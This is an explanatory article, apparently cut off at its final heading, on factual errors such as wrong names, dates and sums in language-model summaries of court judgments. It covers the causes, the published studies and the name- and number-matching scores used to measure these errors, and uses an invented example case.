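# Wrong names, places, dates and figures in AI-generated summaries of court judgments

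## Court judgments, their summaries and the kinds of factual error

A judgment is a court's written decision and the reasons for it. Judgments run to thousands of words, so readers often start with a summary, traditionally written by a lawyer or an editor. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now write such summaries in bulk. Some contain a wrong surname, court, date or sum of money. The sentence containing the mistake can still be fluent, so a reader who does not open the judgment may have no way to notice it.

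### What a judgment contains

Most of a judgment is argument, but the argument depends on many details. Each case in the law reports of the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting for England and Wales (ICLR) opens with the names of the parties, the dates of the hearing and the judgment, the court and the judges. Published American decisions also list the lawyers on each side, according to a research guide from Roosevelt University. The opinion then usually sets out the facts, the relevant statutes and earlier cases before applying the law. An appeal judgment adds the lower courts, the dates of their orders and what they ordered. The court's own order may specify who pays whom, how much and by when.

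Many of these details are of the same kind. One case can easily involve several judges and half a dozen dates, and a summary has to match each one to the right part of the case. The following extract and the people in it are invented.

> *Invented extract, not a real case*
>
> 1. Mr Daniel Okafor appeals against an order that the County Court at Norwich made on 14 March 2019. Ms Priya Nair appeared for Mr Okafor. Mr Tom Ellery appeared for the respondent, Mrs Helen Marsh.
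>
> 2. By a contract of 2 June 2016 Mr Okafor agreed to sell Mrs Marsh a workshop in Lowestoft for £185,000. She paid a deposit of £18,500. He refused to complete the sale.
>
> 3. The judge ordered Mr Okafor to pay Mrs Marsh £42,000, falling to £23,500 if he returned the deposit by 30 April 2019.
>
> 4. We dismiss the appeal.

A correct one-sentence summary would be "The court dismissed Mr Okafor's appeal against an order to pay Mrs Marsh £42,000 (or £23,500 if he returned her deposit by 30 April 2019) for refusing to complete a contract of 2 June 2016 to sell her a workshop in Lowestoft."

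### Who writes the summaries, and for whom

A headnote is a short summary at the head of a judgment in a published law report. According to Oxford University Press's *Reading a case*, the person who reported the case, usually a barrister, writes the headnote, not the judge. A good headnote gives the ratio (the reasoning on which the decision rests) of each point worth reporting, but need not cover every point in the judgment, according to Counsel's *Anatomy of a law report*.

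The US Supreme Court's version is the syllabus, which the Court's reporter of decisions has prepared since the early nineteenth century, according to the Federal Judicial Center. In *CASESUMM*, a collection of 25,600 opinions with their syllabuses, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) report that the justices approve the text and that it must contain the facts, the procedural history, the legal question and the answer. Modern syllabuses give the facts first and then the rulings, under the word "Held".

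The UK Supreme Court publishes press summaries of its decisions, giving the outcome, the reasons, and which judges agreed with whom. In the *Press Summary* of a 2025 case on private hire vehicles, bracketed numbers refer to paragraphs of the judgment, so readers can check the summary quickly. According to a closing note, only the full judgment is authoritative.

When researchers test a model, they usually compare its output with one of these human-written texts, called the reference summary. In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models*, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) used Indian headnotes and British press summaries. The Indian judgments averaged about 4,400 words and their headnotes about 840. The British judgments averaged about 13,000 words and their press summaries about 1,100. In the American collection, opinions since 1980 average 4,151 words and syllabuses 731.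 The human-written summaries are therefore between about a twelfth and a fifth as long as the judgments, and must leave out most of the particulars.

*Multi-LexSum* reports that lawyers and law students spend hours summarizing each case for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a US website about large civil rights lawsuits. An official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority told GovInsider, for *From hours to minutes*, that about two in three Singapore judgments have no human summary and that some run to 100 pages.

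Legal databases are using language models to fill this gap. LawNet, a Singapore legal research service, offers 15,454 AI summaries, structured like headnotes, of judgments that are not in the official law reports. In Canada, the software company Lexum announced in *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections* that its latest projects had added more than 950,000 AI summaries of cases and legislation to the database CanLII.

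In The Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law*, Brenda Alm of CanLII explains that CanLII's summaries must serve both a legal professional in a hurry and someone who has never read a judgment. An outside study that Lexum cites found that users value the summaries mainly for deciding whether a document is worth reading. A wrong detail can do harm even then, since a reader who rejects a case because of its summary never reaches the text that would correct it.

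### Copied sentences and new ones

*How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2023) describes two ways to summarise a judgment by machine. An extractive system selects important sentences and copies them. An abstractive system writes new sentences, as a human summariser normally would. Researchers long relied on extractive systems for judgments but have moved towards abstractive ones, largely because their summaries read more naturally.

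A sentence copied whole from the judgment cannot introduce a wrong name, but copied sentences can still mislead when placed next to each other. Suppose an extractive summary of the invented case read: "Mr Tom Ellery appeared for the respondent, Mrs Helen Marsh. He refused to complete the sale." Both sentences are in the judgment, but together they make it seem that Mr Ellery, the buyer's barrister, committed the seller's breach.

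In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made from 100 news articles, and 30.3% had at least one such problem. Outright misdirection, as in the Ellery example, occurred in 3.9% of the summaries. In 15.4%, a word such as "he" or "that" had lost the thing it referred to, or could refer to several things. The percentages may differ for judgments, but extractive summaries of judgments can clearly go wrong in the same ways.

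A language model produces an abstractive summary one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, on average about three-quarters of an English word. At each step the model takes the judgment and whatever part of the summary it has already produced, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one token is chosen from the likely ones. The step then repeats with that token added. For a judgment $x$ and a summary made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole summary is the product of the steps:

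$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A surname, a date or a sum of money may take several tokens, and the model chooses each token in a separate step. Nothing in this procedure compares the result with the judgment. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examines older systems, most of which were trained to make the words of the reference summary probable. That training does not by itself reward keeping to the source.

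The $x$ in the formula was not always the whole judgment, either. The OpenAI models that Deroy and colleagues tested in 2023 could handle a total of only 4,096 tokens for the instructions, source and answer. The researchers therefore split each judgment into chunks of at most 1,024 words, had the model summarise each chunk separately, and joined the results. By 2024 they could use GPT-4 Turbo, which could handle 128,000 tokens, enough to process most judgments whole.

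### Faithful to the judgment, or true about the world

A summary is faithful if the judgment supports its content, and factual if its content is true. The two usually coincide, but not always. Suppose the contract in the invented case was actually dated 3 June 2016 and the judge wrote "2 June" by mistake. A summary that repeats "2 June" is then faithful but not factual, and correcting the date to "3 June" would make it factual but unfaithful.

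Which of these standards applies depends on the task. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarising might call this a hallucination (the usual term for content that a model makes up) because the answer contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because the answer is true. Liu and colleagues propose that any test should specify what counts as the truth and which source prevails in a conflict. For summaries, they write, the source document usually counts as the truth. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, makes a similar distinction between consistency with a source and correctness about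 the world, and argues that the two need different remedies.

A patient reader with the judgment in hand can settle almost any dispute about a name or a date in the summary. Many other legal uses of a language model don't allow this kind of check. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* makes this point about legal questions and contract drafting, where there may be no single accepted answer to compare the output with. Even where an answer exists, the model may not have been given it. Dahl and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Legal Fictions* that ChatGPT 4 and other public models of the time hallucinated in at least 58% of cases when asked about American case law. That figure is relevant to legal research but is not an error rate for summaries, where the model has the text to work from.

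Checking a summary against a fixed source still requires some interpretation. A summary of the invented case could correctly describe the deposit as 10% of the price, although "10%" appears nowhere in the extract. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. LawNet marks terms in a summary that its software cannot find in the judgment. Its own example is a person's initials in place of the full name, which may not be an error.

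### Four categories of detail

Wrong or added names, places, dates and figures fall into four categories. The table shows one change to the correct summary sentence for each.

| Category | Altered wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported detail (a name) | "an order to pay Mrs Marshall £42,000" | No Mrs Marshall appears in the extract |
| Misplaced detail (a date) | "a contract of 14 March 2019" | This is the date of the county court's order, not of the contract |
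| Dropped detail (a sum) | "an order to pay Mrs Marsh £42,000", with no mention of £23,500 | The debt now looks fixed, though returning the deposit would reduce it |
| True addition (a place) | "a workshop in Lowestoft, Suffolk" | The extract does not mention Suffolk, but Lowestoft is there |

An unsupported detail appears nowhere in the judgment and is not a true fact added from outside it. It is the easiest error to find, since a search for "Marshall" in the judgment returns no results.

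A misplaced detail appears in the judgment, but the summary attaches it to the wrong person, event or amount. A search of the judgment for "14 March 2019" will find the date, so catching the mistake requires a person or program to work out what the date belongs to. Maynez and colleagues call this error intrinsic because the model has misused material from the source. They call an error extrinsic when the material comes from outside the source. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) describe a summary that attaches a number from an article to a different event. They found only 55 such cases among 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in news summaries, and left them out of their experiments.

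Every summary leaves things out, so a dropped detail counts as an error only if the remaining sentence misleads or loses its meaning. The summary of the invented case harmlessly omits both barristers and the price of the workshop. Other researchers define omissions more broadly. *TriBench-Ko (2026)*, a test of language models on Korean judicial work, gives the example of a summary that states the right outcome but leaves out the Supreme Court's answer to the lower court.

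True additions, which are correct details from outside the judgment that do not contradict it, are the hardest to classify. The "3 June" in the earlier example would therefore not qualify. Cao and colleagues give a real example in which a news article mentioned only "Mr Juncker" and the model correctly supplied "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Researchers have not agreed on whether to allow such additions. Maynez and colleagues noted the lack of consensus in 2020 and favoured allowing additions that are true and improve the summary. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which has a language model check summaries of financial texts against a list of ten error types, treats any claim without support in the source as a hallucination, even if it is true.

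The strongest case for allowing additions in legal summaries is that human experts make them. In *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025) counted the organisations, places, people and laws named in expert summaries of European Union acts and of French legal and regulatory texts. They report that 66% of those in the EU summaries and 68% in the French ones did not appear in the source document, though their printed counts for the EU acts give a figure closer to 62%. For instance, one expert summary of an EU regulation lists later regulations that amended it, which the original text could not have contained. Bendahman and colleagues therefore separate factual hallucinations, which domain knowledge confirms, from non-factual ones, such as a model's "Regulation 2017/1939" where the source has 2017/1938.

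These were not judgments, and headnotes may not add as much. An expert who summarises a regulation wants to track its amendments, while a law reporter mostly wants to record what the court decided. Their measurements also depend on what the expert chose to include, because the formula they give counts any name missing from the expert's summary as non-factual, even if it is correct and appears in the source.

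It would also be a mistake to trust a model's additions just because experts add things. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic material in their models' news summaries was wrong. Cao and colleagues examined a later model, counting single names and numbers instead of longer passages, and found 441 true additions and 421 that were false or that they could not confirm. A checker cannot tell true additions from false ones using the judgment alone. The invented extract, for example, shows that "Suffolk" is an addition, but the checker needs a map to know that "Norfolk" would have been an error.

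## Errors found by reading summaries against the judgments, and their causes

Much of what is known about wrong details in AI summaries of judgments comes from two studies by Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, three researchers in India. For *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement Summarization?* (2023), they had several models summarise 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments. They read many of the summaries against the judgments and printed 16 faulty extracts from three cases. The follow-up, *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement Summarization* (2024), adds 12 extracts from two more Indian cases and two UK Supreme Court cases. Heddaya and colleagues also report mistakes in model summaries of US Supreme Court opinions.

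The three researchers concentrated on sentences that had low automatic scores for support or contained a name or number that a program could not find in the judgment, rather than choosing sentences at random. The 28 extracts therefore show which kinds of mistake occur, but not how often. The proportions of each kind may also be unrepresentative, because a search for names missing from the judgment will catch an invented name more easily than a real one in the wrong place.

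Two general-purpose OpenAI models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Davinci, account for 11 of the extracts. Another 11 come from Legal-LED, an older kind of summarising model trained on American legal documents. The other six come from a similar model, Legal-Pegasus, and from versions of both that the researchers trained further on Indian judgments. None comes from GPT-4 Turbo, the newest model in the 2024 study. The model labels may not all be right, because the 2024 paper attributes the same wrong sum to ChatGPT in one place and to Davinci in another.

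### Unsupported details

In one of the Indian judgments, a man had allegedly demanded Rs 29,500 for vacant possession of a flat. ChatGPT's summary mentions Rs 27,000 in banknotes and an outstanding balance of Rs 26,500, but neither figure is in the judgment. In the same summary, a magistrate convicts the man under section 387 of the Indian Penal Code, which is not in the judgment either. Section 387 covers extortion by threats of death or serious injury, so a reader would think the man had threatened somebody's life.

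The British cases produced similar mistakes. In one, two Moroccan women had sued the embassies of Sudan and Libya. Davinci's summary described one of them as Tunisian, though the judgment does not mention Tunisia. In the other, a woman was in dispute with the Serious Organised Crime Agency, a British law enforcement body. According to Davinci's summary, the agency wanted to recover £4.5m from her. That sum is not in the judgment, but "US $2.5m" is, as is a separate reference to clause 4.5 in a settlement deed. Deroy and colleagues think the model mixed up the two. This mistake would be hard to catch by machine, since a program that compares only numbers could find "4.5" in the judgment and accept the sentence.

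Legal-LED's invented details are cruder. Its summary of a sales tax case that Deroy and colleagues date to 1961 attributes the judgment to a federal court in New York and dates it September 27, 2019. Legal-Pegasus gave September 27, 1960 for the same case, so the day and month probably came from the judgment and only the year was invented. Legal-LED also placed Indian cases before a "U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Madras" and another for the "District of Ludhiana". Its summary of the British dispute over $2.5m wrongly states that the senior judge Lord Neuberger agreed to a court order forbidding him to commit securities fraud in future.

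Few readers would believe that about Lord Neuberger. The wrong nationality and the wrong sums are more dangerous because nothing about them looks odd.

Invented citations can also look ordinary. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025), Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues trained a model to write "guiding principles", the short statements of law that Germany's Federal Court of Justice often publishes with its judgments. Five legal professionals compared a sample of the model's principles with the court's own. They noted that some of the model's principles cited legal literature or decisions of the court that did not exist or had nothing to do with the case.

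### Misplaced details

The worst mistake in the two Indian studies comes from a contempt of court case. The judgment lists A. S. R. Chari and three other lawyers as appearing for the appellants. In ChatGPT's summary, these four lawyers are the appellants, and a court has found them guilty of contempt and sentenced each of them. Almost everything in the mistaken passage appears in the judgment, so searching the judgment for the surnames would not reveal the error. Deroy and colleagues describe errors like this as very difficult to detect automatically.

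Legal-LED gave some judges names taken partly from lawyers in the same case. In a case from Madras, the judge was V. Ramaswami and one of the lawyers was M. K. Ramamurthi. The summary attributes a ruling to "M.K. Ramaswami", who does not exist and whose name combines the lawyer's initials with the judge's surname. In the land case that Legal-LED placed in an American court in Ludhiana, an advocate called K. L. Mehta seems to have become a judge called M. L. Mehta. Such names fall between two categories, because the person is invented but most of the name comes from the judgment.

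Some other misplaced details involve companies and places. In Legal-Pegasus's summary of the sales tax case, the firm Daulatram Rameshwarlal sells castor oil to itself, and in another sentence it is wrongly given a fellow appellant called "Daulatram Rameshwarlal J.M." Davinci's summary of the contempt case contains the phrase "the language used, Deoria", although Deoria is a place.

### Dropped details

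Several extracts break off where a law's name should appear. In ChatGPT's summary of the contempt case, a man applies "under sections 4 and 5 of the", and then a new sentence begins. The missing name is the Contempt of Courts Act, 1952. In the case of the two Moroccan women, ChatGPT's summary refers to the "United Nations Convention on Jur" and then moves on to the European Court of Human Rights. The full title is the United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and their Property. In the land case, ChatGPT's summary gives an Act's number, "44 of 1954", but not its name.

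A missing condition is harder to notice than the gaps in these sentences. In the sales tax judgment, the buyer must ordinarily obtain the export licence under a certain type of contract, but in one special case the courts put the duty on the sellers. Legal-Pegasus's summary gives both as general rules, so they contradict each other. A version of Legal-LED with extra training on Indian data wrote that "the Court was right in holding that the Court was wrong", without indicating which was the Supreme Court and which was the Bombay High Court.

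*Abstractive Summarization of Dutch Court Verdicts Using Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Van de Luijtgaarden, Prijs and colleagues, 2022) reports similar gaps in Dutch summaries. Its main example is a case about quarantine facilities for live shellfish, in which someone had asked for disciplinary proceedings over an alleged breach of the shellfish regulation. The model's summary refers to a breach of "the prohibition in Article 2, first", without naming the regulation and with the paragraph number cut off. The official summary doesn't name the regulation either, but the model's summary cites an article without saying which law it belongs to, and almost every law has an article 2.

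The same summary states as fact that the defendant failed to decide whether to start proceedings, but in the judgment the appellant only "claims" this. The researchers also complain that the summary does not make it clear that the defendant had been accused, not found guilty.

One of the researchers read 40 Dutch judgments in full and rated the official summaries and those written by BART, a newer model, from 1 to 5. BART's summaries averaged 4.03 for how well their details agreed with the judgment, and the official ones averaged 4.80. These are one reader's ratings, but they are not limited to sentences that a program had already flagged, as the Indian extracts are.

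### American training documents

The cause of a wrong detail usually can't be determined from the detail alone. Of these mistakes, the naming of American courts has the best-supported explanation. Legal-LED and Legal-Pegasus were both trained to summarise legal documents on about 2,700 notices and complaints about lawsuits by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. This training makes the documents' stock phrases very probable. A typical one states that a US District Court judge, titled "the Honorable", entered "a final judgment" against a defendant. Given an Indian judgment, Legal-LED apparently still began with the stock phrase and then filled the gaps with names and places from the case. That would explain the Southern District of Madras, and perhaps the year 2019.

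Deroy and colleagues say this is "probably" the cause, and they have two pieces of evidence. They saw no American courts in the summaries by ChatGPT and Davinci, which had much broader training, or in those by Legal-LED after they trained it further on 7,030 Indian judgments and their headnotes. The second observation is close to an experiment, because the same model stopped making the mistake when its training changed.

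Two things do not quite fit. Legal-Pegasus had the same American training, yet none of its printed extracts mentions an American court. The 2024 paper also prints nearly the same sentence about "the Honorable Chandrasekhar A. Lama", a garbled version of an Indian judge's name, once as Legal-LED's output and once as ChatGPT's. The wording is so typical of Legal-LED that a labelling mistake seems more likely than ChatGPT having produced it too.

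### Cutting judgments into pieces

ChatGPT and Davinci had to summarise each judgment in separate pieces of at most 1,024 words. In the test, an average Indian judgment of about 4,800 words was split into five pieces, and an average British one of about 14,500 words into fifteen.

Deroy and colleagues found that broken-off sentences mostly occur at the joins between pieces. They do not explain why, but their settings suggest that the model probably reached its output limit before it had finished, even in the middle of the word "Jurisdictional". They gave each piece a share of the summary in proportion to its length, about 200 words for a full piece of an average Indian judgment and about 77 for a British one, and used the same number as a hard limit on the model's output. They describe the limit as a number of words, but OpenAI's software counts tokens, and 200 tokens make only about 150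 words. All four of the OpenAI extracts that break off in mid-sentence also came from a prompt that asked for a summary without giving any length.

This cannot fully explain the missing names. The sentence with "44 of 1954" continues normally after the gap, so the limit did not cut it off.

Cutting could also cause wrong names indirectly. A piece from the middle of a judgment may refer to "the appellant" or "the said Act" when the name is several pieces back. The model then has to use the same vague term or guess the name. The 2024 study allows a rough test because it also used a version of ChatGPT that could take pieces of 8,192 words, enough for almost every Indian judgment tested. With the short pieces, 90.1% of the names and 95.6% of the numbers in the summaries also occurred in the judgment. With the long pieces, 94.4% and 97.5% did. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given every judgment whole,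 scored 94.2% and 97.8% with much the same instruction.

Cutting the judgments probably caused some of the unmatched names, though the two versions of ChatGPT may have differed in other ways. Most of the unmatched names remained even when the model had the entire judgment. Some of these may be harmless, such as a name written in a different form.

Deroy and colleagues had chosen the short pieces because summaries made from them scored higher on most measures of similarity to the headnote. They suggest that the models lost track of the context in longer pieces. But using short pieces may also have made the names and numbers less accurate.

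Van de Luijtgaarden and colleagues note that their models handled long judgments by ignoring everything after a fixed length, for example 1,024 words. The court's order usually comes at the end of a judgment, so a model that stops early may miss it.

Other systems summarise each piece of a judgment and then summarise the summaries. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that this can amplify invented content. If the first round produces a wrong name, the second round has only the wrong name to work from. In their tests on legal and narrative texts, summaries improved when the model had access to passages from the original while merging.

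### Lawyers listed next to the parties

The contempt case suggests another cause. The list of counsel gives four lawyers' full names directly before the words "for the appellants", so a model summarising the conviction could mistake the lawyers for their clients.

This explanation is plausible but still conjecture. It could be tested by deleting the list of counsel, running the same model again and seeing whether the error disappears. Deroy and colleagues do not report such a test. Two of the Legal-LED extracts offer some support, though, because the names of the invented judges M. K. Ramaswami and M. L. Mehta both seem to come partly from the names of lawyers in the case.

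Cutting the judgments to their first 1,024 words may have made the problem worse, because it removed later text that could help a model identify the appellants. The full judgment includes that text but still contains the list of counsel.

### Names and numbers built from fragments

Models split rare words into more tokens than common ones, so they have more chances to get an unusual surname or a sum of money wrong. Many of the mistakes look like they arose this way. For example, Rs 26,500 differs from Rs 29,500 by one digit. Similarly, if a model splits "Ramamurthi" and "Ramaswami" after "Rama", it can continue "M. K. Rama" with either ending.

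The clearest examples are wrong numbers for European Union laws. In the study by Bendahman and colleagues, models wrote "525/2013" for Regulation 347/2013 and apparently "2019/977" for Regulation 2019/979. One summary cites a Regulation "809/1273", which seems to combine 809/2004, the number in the document, with 2020/1273, another regulation mentioned in the same summary. Another model got the number 994/2010 right but called the law a Decision instead of a Regulation.

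None of these studies tests whether splitting causes the errors. A test would need to compare names that a model stores whole with names it has to assemble, in the same kind of document. The pattern also fits the simpler explanation that models mix up similar things, however they split them.

Chance may also have contributed. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. In the 2023 study it was 0.7 for ChatGPT and Davinci, so they could sometimes pick a less likely digit or syllable. Steffes and colleagues used a method that always picks the most likely token, as a temperature of zero does, and their model still invented citations, so this kind of mistake can happen without random choice.

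Older models had a different problem with rare words. The Dutch model that dropped the shellfish regulation had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words, and Van de Luijtgaarden and colleagues think it left out the regulation because it had not seen the name before. But they also limited each sentence to 30 tokens. That limit may explain the omission just as well, because the sentence that ends "Article 2, first" has about 28 words and punctuation marks in the English translation.

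### Learning from summaries that contain outside details

Bendahman and colleagues studied expert summaries of documents other than judgments and found that roughly two-thirds of the names and laws in them came from outside the source document. They counted 4,148 such items in the EU summaries, of which 2,484 appeared in none of the source documents in the collection. In the French summaries, 989 of the 1,242 names of people were missing from the document being summarised. These counts make the summaries look even harder to learn from.

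If an expert's summary cites a regulation that the judgment does not mention, training on that summary rewards the model for producing a number that was not in its input. The model can learn that a regulation number belongs at that point in the summary, but often cannot learn which one. When it later summarizes a new judgment, it may produce a correctly formatted but incorrect number.

The outside details have been measured, but their effect on the models is largely conjecture. Bendahman and colleagues' results give that conjecture limited support. They compared a model trained on the EU summaries with Mixtral, a general-purpose model which they had not trained on those summaries. Of the names and laws the trained model produced, 73% were missing from the expert's summary, compared with 76% for Mixtral. The measure is crude, as noted earlier, but Mixtral did no better without the training.

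Training on summaries that contain details from outside the source text is probably a weaker cause of errors for judgments than for legislation. When Deroy and colleagues trained Legal-LED and Legal-Pegasus on Indian headnotes, the share of names and numbers that matched the judgment went up. We would expect that share to fall if the headnotes were full of outside details.

### What remains when a model reads the whole judgment

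Models can now read an ordinary judgment at once, so it no longer needs to be split into pieces, with tight limits on each, and joined back together. Splitting is still common for very long texts, but Ou and Lapata are writing about documents of more than 100,000 tokens, far longer than most judgments. The American stock phrases came from narrow training that current general-purpose models have not had.

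The other causes could all still produce errors, but it is harder to say how much they matter because the 2025 and 2026 research discussed here includes no close reading of summaries by the newest models. That research consists of a study of a small model and several tests of related tasks.

The small model, the German one, had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could take in about 32,000 tokens. The court's reasons averaged about 6,800 tokens, and fewer than 1% were too long for the model. Cutting off long texts therefore cannot explain most of its invented citations, nor can random choice. But Steffes and colleagues gave the model only the reasons, without the part of the judgment that recounts the lower court's decision. They also trained it on the court's own guiding principles, which could have taught it to cite decisions without teaching it which ones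 to cite, though they did not test this.

A stronger model still invents details from memory. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam Writing Task* (2026) reports a law graduate's check of the laws and precedents cited in 189 exam answers. When OpenAI's o3 was given only the question, 34.7% of its citations were false, compared with 22.8% when it was also given sample answers and the text of the law. For Claude 3 Opus, the rate fell from 14.6% to 5.1%. An exam answer requires knowledge that a summary does not, so these rates are a poor guide to error rates in summaries, but they suggest that supplying the right text reduces invention without eliminating it.

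Newer research has also found misplaced details. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tests systems that find Canadian cases and answer questions from them. It examined a sample of 25 claims that an automatic checker had marked as unsupported. Two of them, judging by the reported percentages, were correct statements credited to the wrong document. The checker made a similar mistake in one claim, confusing the government with the employer. A summary of a single judgment offers fewer chances for such confusion, but it can still happen because many judgments discuss several earlier cases with similar facts.

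*TriBench-Ko* tests the most recent models in these studies. It gives a model a text from a Korean case and a prepared statement, and asks whether the statement is right. In the summary questions, the text is the full decision and the statement is a possible summary. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 0.933 out of 1 on statements with invented content but only 0.533 on statements that left out something essential, which is not far above guessing. Both scores also cover three other legal tasks, and the questions test whether a model can recognise a bad summary rather than write a good one. If the pattern carries over to writing, readers of a 2026 model's summary should worry more about a missing condition on a sum of money than about an invented sum.

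## Counting names and numbers that do not match the judgment

Close reading shows which mistakes models make, but it is too slow to show how often they make them. A program can check every name and number in hundreds of summaries against the judgments within minutes. Deroy and colleagues (2023) defined two scores based on this check, NEPrec for names and NumPrec for numbers.

### How the scores work

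NEPrec (named-entity precision) is the share of the names in a summary that also occur in the judgment. NumPrec is the same share for numbers.

$$\text{NEPrec} = \frac{\text{names in the summary that also occur in the judgment}}{\text{all names in the summary}}$$

$$\text{NumPrec} = \frac{\text{numbers in the summary that also occur in the judgment}}{\text{all numbers in the summary}}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. If a summary contains 20 names and 18 of them are in the judgment, its NEPrec is 0.9. A model's score is the average over all the judgments in the test, so a summary with four names counts as much as one with forty.

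To find the names, the researchers ran spaCy, a free text-analysis toolkit, on both the judgment and the summary. Its name recogniser is a neural network trained on text in which people had marked the names by hand. It uses clues such as capital letters and neighbouring words to predict where a name starts and ends, and whether it refers to a person, an organisation or a place.

Numbers are easier to find than names because digits are distinct from letters. The researchers say only that they used "the standard Python library" to find numbers, so it is unclear whether "14 March 2019" counts as one item or as two numbers, 14 and 2019.

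### The invented case, scored

The correct summary of the invented case contains three names (Okafor, Marsh and Lowestoft) and six numbers, counting "£42,000" as one number and "2 June 2016" as two. All nine items are in the extract. The table shows the scores after each of the four changes described earlier.

| Version of the sentence | NEPrec | NumPrec |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3/3 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
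| "Mrs Marshall" instead of "Mrs Marsh" | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Contract dated 14 March 2019 instead of 2 June 2016 | 3/3 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
| No mention of £23,500 or the deadline for it | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| "Suffolk" added after "Lowestoft" | 3/4 = 0.75 | 6/6 = 1 |

Only one of the three errors lowers a score. Adding "Suffolk" is harmless but also lowers a score, so the sentence with the correct county scores worse than the one with the wrong date.

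### Scores for the models of 2023

Deroy and colleagues published a larger set of scores in 2024, for 100 Indian and 100 UK Supreme Court judgments. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not cover newer ones. For the general-purpose models, the table gives the scores for summaries produced by a plain request to summarise the document in a certain number of words. Llama 2 is a model that Meta released for anyone to download.

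| Model | Indian NEPrec | Indian NumPrec | UK NEPrec | UK NumPrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-LED | 0.719 | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.914 |
| Legal-Pegasus | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.959 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.883 | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Davinci | 0.895 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.977 |
| ChatGPT, short pieces | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.921 | 0.933 |
| ChatGPT, long pieces | 0.944 | 0.975 | 0.956 | 0.981 |
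| GPT-4 Turbo, whole judgment | 0.942 | 0.978 | 0.937 | 0.955 |

Legal-LED did worst on the Indian judgments, as expected, since it tends to invent American courts. In every row, numbers matched more often than names. Models may copy numbers more reliably, but names also come in more forms and are harder for software to recognise.

Every model except GPT-4 Turbo had a higher NEPrec on the British judgments than on the Indian ones. This could be because British judgments are easier to summarise or because the software recognises British names more reliably. The British judgments were also about three times as long, so a wrong name had more chances to match something by accident.

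Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 probably mean little. When GPT-4 Turbo received "Tl;Dr" (too long; didn't read) instead of the plain request, its UK scores rose to 0.956 and 0.983, but its Indian scores fell to 0.905 and 0.966. ChatGPT's Indian NEPrec was 0.917 in the 2023 study and 0.901 in the 2024 one, with almost the same prompt.

The problem also occurs in summaries of other documents. ChatGPT scored 0.927 for names and 0.946 for numbers on 100 US government reports, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.952 and 0.984.

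### From a score to errors per summary

An NEPrec of 0.901 sounds high, but a summary contains many names. Deroy and colleagues report that ChatGPT's summaries contained 16.5 on average. They do not say which judgments this figure describes, but they give it while comparing two prompts that they compare only on the Indian set. ChatGPT's score there was 0.901, so the average number of unmatched names per summary was roughly:

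$$16.5 \times (1 - 0.901) \approx 1.6$$

With the same number of names, GPT-4 Turbo would have about one unmatched name per summary and Legal-LED between four and five.

These are approximations, because multiplying two averages gives the exact answer only if summaries with many names match as well as those with few. The figure of 16.5 also looks low for summaries with a target length of about 930 words, so it may include each different name only once. A wrong name that appears five times would then add only one to the total.

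A reader may care more about whether a summary contains any wrong name at all. If each of $n$ names has the same probability $p$ of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is $p^n$. For 16 names and an accuracy of 99% per name:

$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$$

If 99% of names matched the judgment, about one in seven summaries with 16 names would still contain a wrong name. At GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 94.2% on Indian judgments, the chance that all 16 names match is 38%, and at ChatGPT's 90.1% it is 19%. For 99 in 100 summaries to have no wrong names, a model could get only about one name in 1,600 wrong.

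Errors are probably not independent. A model that mistakes a lawyer for the appellant may well repeat the mistake in several sentences. If errors cluster like this, then at 99% accuracy more than 85% of the summaries would have no errors, but the others would have more errors each.

The share of summaries containing an error depends on how many names they include as well as how accurate those names are. In a French experiment, *Quelles évolutions sur cette loi ?* (2023), Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues had four models summarise short articles about legal news, then looked for names and laws that were not in the article. Two of the models had similar rates, with 19% of the names and laws in BART's summaries and 22% of those in T5's missing from the article. But 25% of BART's summaries contained at least one such item, compared with 47% of T5's, because T5 included far more names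 and laws in its summaries.

### Errors that match

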